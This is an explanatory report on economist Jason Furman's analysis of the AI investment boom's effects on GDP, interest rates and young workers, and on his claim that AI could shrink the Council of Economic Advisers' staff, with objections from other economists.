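Gangnes estimates that AI-related stock gains have added between $255 billion and $509 billion to consumer spending since late 2022. If households spent all of that in a single year, it would equal roughly 0.8 to 1.5 percent of GDP. Furman puts the stock market's contribution at only about 0.3 percent, but he has already subtracted the effects of imports and higher interest rates. Both estimates also depend on how much of the stock market's rise is attributed to AI, since some AI-related companies would have become more valuable anyway.

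AI stock gains can disappear much faster than data centers. In Furman's simulation, if the buildout ended and those gains vanished, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which he calls "nothing resembling a recession." Imports would limit the damage, because foreign suppliers would lose most of the canceled orders. EPI's figures give a similar result. A $10 trillion fall in stock wealth would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP.

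But the model produces a mild downturn largely because its equations work about the same way in both directions, so a boom that raises GDP by 0.6 percent becomes a bust that lowers it by about 0.6 percent. Real busts can be worse than the booms before them if lenders fail or frightened companies stop investing. Furman questions whether the downturn would be mild, and he sees the stock market as the main source of risk. In the 2025 interview, he thought the danger was a shallow recession that the Fed could counter by cutting interest rates, more like the end of the dot-com boom than the housing crash. He was not sure that a bust would cause a recession at all.

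Whether a bust would spread depends partly on who has lent money for the data centers. EPI found little cause for alarm, because companies were paying for most of the buildout from their own profits. But Van Nieuwerburgh, using more recent figures, expects capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be the first time it exceeds the cash their businesses generate. Developers and lenders are supplying more of the money through leases, private loans and separate companies that own individual projects. These arrangements can hide how much debt depends on continued demand from a few AI firms. FRB/US is poorly suited to estimating that kind of risk, so Furman's half a point is better read as an estimate for an orderly drop in spending than for a panic.

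### Why the boom pushes interest rates up

During a recession, a company building a data center can hire unemployed electricians. When nearly everyone has a job, it must pay more to attract them from other projects. Competition for workers and materials then raises costs across the economy. When the Fed responds by raising interest rates, some families and companies postpone building, which frees workers for data centers. The economy gets more data centers but less of other things, so GDP rises by less than the increase in AI spending.

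There are some signs that AI spending is crowding out other investment. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have climbed for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centers. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, adjusted for costs, nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent, and factory construction fell by 22 percent. The timing is consistent with crowding out, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the declines. EPI had already seen investment outside AI shrinking in 2025 and blamed uncertainty about tariffs, deportations and the independence of the Fed, along with pressure on interest rates from new budget legislation.

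Kevin Hassett, then President Trump's chief economic adviser, made the opposite argument about interest rates. Quartz reports that he expected data center spending to eventually make workers more productive, letting the economy grow without inflation. That would "take the pressure off the Fed" and allow lower rates. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen to lead the Fed, held a similar view and called AI the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes.

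Furman could accept that AI will eventually raise supply and still disagree about current interest rates, because the spending comes before the added supply. In the interview around the start of November 2025, he said he would narrowly have opposed the Fed's latest rate cut, and he warned of feeding a stock market bubble. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) describes Warsh's view as a long-run bet at a time when AI is clearly adding to inflation.

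Warsh, by then Fed chairman, linked the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure that October, according to Almazora (2026) in *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*. His speech on AI a month later did not mention inflation. He said AI could keep growth well above its long-run average by speeding up innovation, but warned that disappointing returns could cause stock prices to fall and unemployment to rise. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data centers for faster price increases. After inflation accelerated in October, many of them signaled support for further rate increases, including in December.

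Furman estimates that AI has raised productivity by about half a percentage point since 2019, nearly as much as the 0.6 percent he estimates it has added to GDP through demand. The two effects do not necessarily cancel out, because the 0.6 percent is what remains after higher interest rates have held spending back, and Furman considers the evidence for a productivity gain debatable. The productivity effect would become the larger of the two if his forecast came true. Two years of productivity growth one percentage point above its old pace would raise what the economy can produce by about 2 percent, while even a buildout that keeps growing would raise GDP by only 0.7 percent through demand by the end of 2028.

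Even if AI helps bring inflation down, interest rates could remain higher than they were before the boom. People who expect higher incomes have less reason to save, and companies that expect faster growth have more reason to borrow and invest. Both tend to raise the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" that many inflation-adjusted estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and they examine AI as one possible cause.

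## Which jobs AI can do, and who is at risk

Furman thinks AI has begun to disrupt work for some young people and in some sectors, but not yet widely. In *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past and present* (2024), he wrote that work had changed "surprisingly little" in fifteen years, apart from the shift to working from home. By November 2026, he was describing "very difficult and challenging issues" in "certain pockets of the labor market," citing a Stanford study of young workers. The national unemployment rate is a poor measure of such disruption, partly because AI spending also creates jobs. In Furman's simulation, the AI spending boom had lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

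### The evidence on young workers

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, compares occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of their tasks generative AI can do or help with. It uses payroll records for millions of workers through June 2026 from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. The study found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

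The 19 percent gap measures young people's employment in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed jobs were laid off. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100,000 young people, and the less exposed group grows to 125,000. A 19 percent gap would leave the exposed group at about 101,000, slightly larger than before. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people. The gap was concentrated in occupations where AI mainly substitutes for people's work, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers.

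The gap has also grown since July 2025, when it was about 15 percent, according to 冷眸's Chinese commentary on the revised study, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the gap persisted when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrank when they controlled for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. It was also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

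It is hard to separate the effect of AI from other reasons a company might stop hiring. An earlier version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared workers while controlling for shocks to individual firms, and estimated a relative decline of 16 percent. In the newer data, the results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the comparison allows for each firm's overall hiring.

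French data show a similar pattern in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu of UCLA looked at unemployment instead and found no significant increase. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer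 of 2026 with earlier summers.

Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. If unemployment rose equally in all three groups, a weak economy would be a more likely explanation than a problem specific to new graduates. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. This was still true when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, which raised the rate by nearly two points. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in 2026 in occupations suited to remote work.

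The American studies can both be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a sales job, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The effect would also be smaller across all graduates than in exposed occupations. For illustration, suppose a third of graduates want exposed jobs and 19 percent of those jobs disappear. About 6 percent of graduates would have to look for other work. If three quarters of them found it, unemployment among all recent graduates would rise by about 1.6 points, which could be hard to detect in a household survey. Graduates who went back to school instead would not be in Fairlie and Wu's sample.

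These findings fit Furman's description of trouble in pockets. There is fairly strong evidence that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause.

### Why he looks at the task mix

Furman thinks a worker's risk depends more on the combination of tasks that makes up the job than on seniority or talent. He set out the argument after former colleagues objected to his remark that he would choose AI over 20 staff members at the Council of Economic Advisers. He wrote that the remark "may have understated the case," because about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 people did when he ran it.

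The council's staff included about ten senior economists and ten junior staffers. In Furman's smaller version, AI would do most of the analysis and writing. The remaining people would attend meetings, deal with Congress and the press, and talk constantly with economists inside and outside the administration, who would challenge their ideas and suggest new ones.

Furman's main example is his own career. As a junior staffer at the Council of Economic Advisers in the Clinton years, he wrote short memos and helped Joseph Stiglitz and then Janet Yellen with their speeches. He believes AI could do 95 percent of that job under the direction of senior people. The other 5 percent was accompanying Stiglitz on trips, which once meant finding him a new tie after he spilled something on his. Furman also compares the council with the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House office that coordinates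 economic policy, where he worked twice.

| Job | Main tasks | Furman's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Junior CEA staffer | Tracking data, short analyses, drafting memos and reports | AI could do 95 percent of his own former job |
| Some senior CEA economists | Analysis and writing at a computer | AI could do most of the work |
| CEA chair | Briefing the president, testifying to Congress, meetings, speeches | AI could not replace the chair |
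| Junior NEC staffer | Running meetings, building coalitions, carrying out policy | Probably safer than many senior CEA economists |

The two offices hire similar people, particularly for junior jobs, so a measure of AI exposure based on occupation could give them the same score. Furman warns that such measures are unlikely to capture the differences between the offices. The Stanford study he cites also compares whole occupations, so it could miss large differences within them.

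If AI can do 95 percent of a job, an employer might cut more than the most routine positions. Twenty such jobs would leave enough work for one full-time employee, who could do it all if the remaining tasks were easy to combine. They may not be, because one person cannot accompany several officials on different trips, and someone who has to explain an analysis in a meeting may need to have worked on it. Furman's staffing figures are his judgment as an experienced manager, and he has not tested them in a working office.

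### The AI research behind his claim

Furman bases his view of AI partly on two of his own projects. One is Econvitals, a website that offers economic data, research summaries and an analysis of whether Federal Reserve officials favor higher or lower interest rates. He built it in his spare time with Anthropic's Claude, some checking by OpenAI's Codex and a little help from research assistants. Irwin estimates that work on this scale used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget.

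His other project, Paperwright, produces complete economics papers. A user types a topic, and Claude chooses a question, reads earlier research, gathers data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. The system then puts the paper through simulated peer review and checks its numbers and citations. On the morning of his November 18 podcast recording, Furman gave it one sentence about Britain's minimum wage, then taught a class and ate lunch, and three hours later he had a 90-page paper.

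One of the five papers he has posted is about whether a county's first data center raises electricity prices. It covers openings in 182 counties and finds no detectable change in household prices over the following six years, although the results do not rule out an increase of about 4.5 percent. The prompt was far longer than a sentence. It specified the price data, suggested how to date each opening and named the statistical methods, so an economist had already made some of the most important decisions.

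Furman presents the papers as experiments and says in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* that nobody has verified, edited or reviewed them, that they may contain mistakes and that they do not represent his views. Yet he told Irwin that AI output is "completely reliable" when other AI agents check the facts. Fact-checking alone would not show whether a paper's conclusions are right, because a poorly designed study can produce accurate numbers. Furman also said AI was less creative than the best people and better at routine analysis than at groundbreaking ideas.

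These projects show that AI can produce the kinds of documents that junior economists write. They are weaker evidence that ten people could run the CEA, because a president does not depend on Econvitals for advice and Furman can ignore a bad paper.

### What other economists object to

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, thinks Furman underestimates how much the council's analysis depends on its audience. Bernstein says in Irwin (2026), *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, that White House officials want to know how a new economic report fits their agenda or the president's trip that day. He considers "reading-the-room" an essential human skill that AI lacks and probably always will. But he also called AI "likely to be a significant productivity enhancer" in a conversation with Furman published by Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*.

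Furman agrees that people must handle the meetings, so he would keep about ten staff. The disagreement is over how easily the rest of the work can be separated from those meetings. Furman's smaller staff might manage if a few senior people can explain to an AI system what the president needs. But the council would need more people than he suggests if the person writing the memo must also know the officials and their concerns.

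Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked for Furman at the Council of Economic Advisers, asks where senior economists would come from if the council stopped hiring junior ones. She wrote that no model does what Furman's staff did next, and Irwin quotes her list, which includes founding the Yale Budget Lab, running economic policy at the Treasury and serving in later administrations.

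Furman largely accepts this concern. He credits his junior job and the mentoring he received there with making him who he is, but he still finds it hard to defend jobs that AI could mostly do, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the dispute, *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”，奥巴马前顾问引爆论战* (2026). In a Bloomberg interview that November, he warned that AI's greatest risk may be that it undermines how people learn the professions that remain, according to ПРАЙМ's *Бывший экономист Белого дома Фурман предрек замену экономистов на ИИ* (2026). He thought universities such as Harvard might have to offer more professional training, and that students would need to become much better at using AI and at recognizing where judgment, creativity and personal skills still matter.

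The problem follows from Furman's own argument about tasks. AI could not do his job as chair, but he prepared for that job partly by doing work that AI can now do. 冷眸 makes a similar point about office jobs, where beginners develop judgment through low-risk tasks such as searching for information, writing first drafts and filling in spreadsheets. Employers may also have little reason to preserve such work for training, because beginners can take their skills to another employer. A government could pay for junior positions as training even if AI did the work more cheaply. That would address Sahm's concern, and Furman would not have to change his mind about what AI can do.

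In a Bloomberg column summarized by 凤凰网, Sahm also objects that the council exists to stop bad ideas, and that people are more willing than AI to point them out. Her best example is Kenneth Arrow, a future Nobel laureate who worked at the council in the 1960s. Arrow often said that the most valuable thing he ever did was writing a memo there against a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Sahm argues that economists on leave from universities or other agencies have less to lose by saying no than political appointees do. In her experience, junior staff are also good at noticing when something is wrong, because they have not yet absorbed all of the profession's doctrines.

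Sahm gives an example from her time at the council. The president had read that nearly half of Americans could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something, and he wanted to know why this was still true seven years into a recovery. Sahm and her colleagues searched every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. She says AI would have made the data work faster but could not have supplied a better answer, because nobody had one. She later ran the Federal Reserve survey that included the $400 question.

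Furman's smaller council would still have people whose job included challenging ideas. He also distinguishes between reproducing what the council did, which he thinks AI could mostly manage, and deciding what it should do in future. Sahm's objection is mainly about that decision. Her examples suggest a risk in relying on an AI system for criticism, since a chair can ignore it more easily than a colleague. They do not show that a current system would fail to criticize a dangerous plan if someone asked it to. Sahm does see uses for AI in checking work and saving time, and she wants the council to use it to improve without shrinking.

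Casey Mulligan, an economist who served at the CEA in President Trump's first term, disputes the assumption that faster research requires fewer researchers. According to Irwin, Mulligan said that when he built AI tools at two federal offices, "we needed more economists rather than fewer" because demand for their work increased. When a technology makes something cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers, an effect economists call a Jevons paradox.

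If AI lets each economist write 3.5 times as many reports, an office needs fewer economists unless it wants at least 3.5 times as many reports. Mulligan's offices apparently had enough unmet demand. The CEA may have less, because its most important reader is a president with limited time. Furman's comparison holds the council's output roughly constant, so it does not measure how much more work the White House would want. His comments to Irwin suggest that he would prefer better research to more of it. Improving quality could also create work for economists, though probably for people with different skills from those who now write routine reports.

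### One office and the whole economy

If ten people could do the work of 35, output per person would rise 3.5-fold. Furman forecasts that output per hour across the economy will grow 2.5 percent a year, which after ten years would leave it only about 10 percent higher than if it had grown at the earlier pace of 1.5 percent. The gain at the council would probably be somewhat less than 3.5-fold, since Furman says ten people could do "most" of the work and the calculation leaves out the cost of AI, but it would still be much larger than the gain across the economy.

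Part of the explanation could be that most jobs, such as nursing, electrical work or restaurant cooking, involve much less analysis and writing at a computer than the council's work does. In Benjamin Jones's model, the work that AI cannot do limits the total gain. If AI made workers 3.5 times as productive in about 13 percent of all work, overall productivity would rise by 10 percent. If the share were 30 percent, productivity would rise by about 27 percent.

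Slow adoption would reduce the gain further. If 40 percent of work were suited to such a change but employers reorganized only a third of it within ten years, the share would again be about 13 percent. Furman told Yicai that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well, and Federal Reserve researchers found that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Furman has made the points about adoption and about work that needs people separately, so combining them to explain the difference is an inference. The shares in these examples are illustrative.

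The effect on GDP also depends on what happens to the other 25 people. If they find new jobs, the economy gains whatever they produce there. If they remain unemployed, output per hour may rise while GDP does not. National accounts value most public services at what they cost to provide, so if a council gave the same advice with ten people, the accounts could show lower output and no productivity gain.
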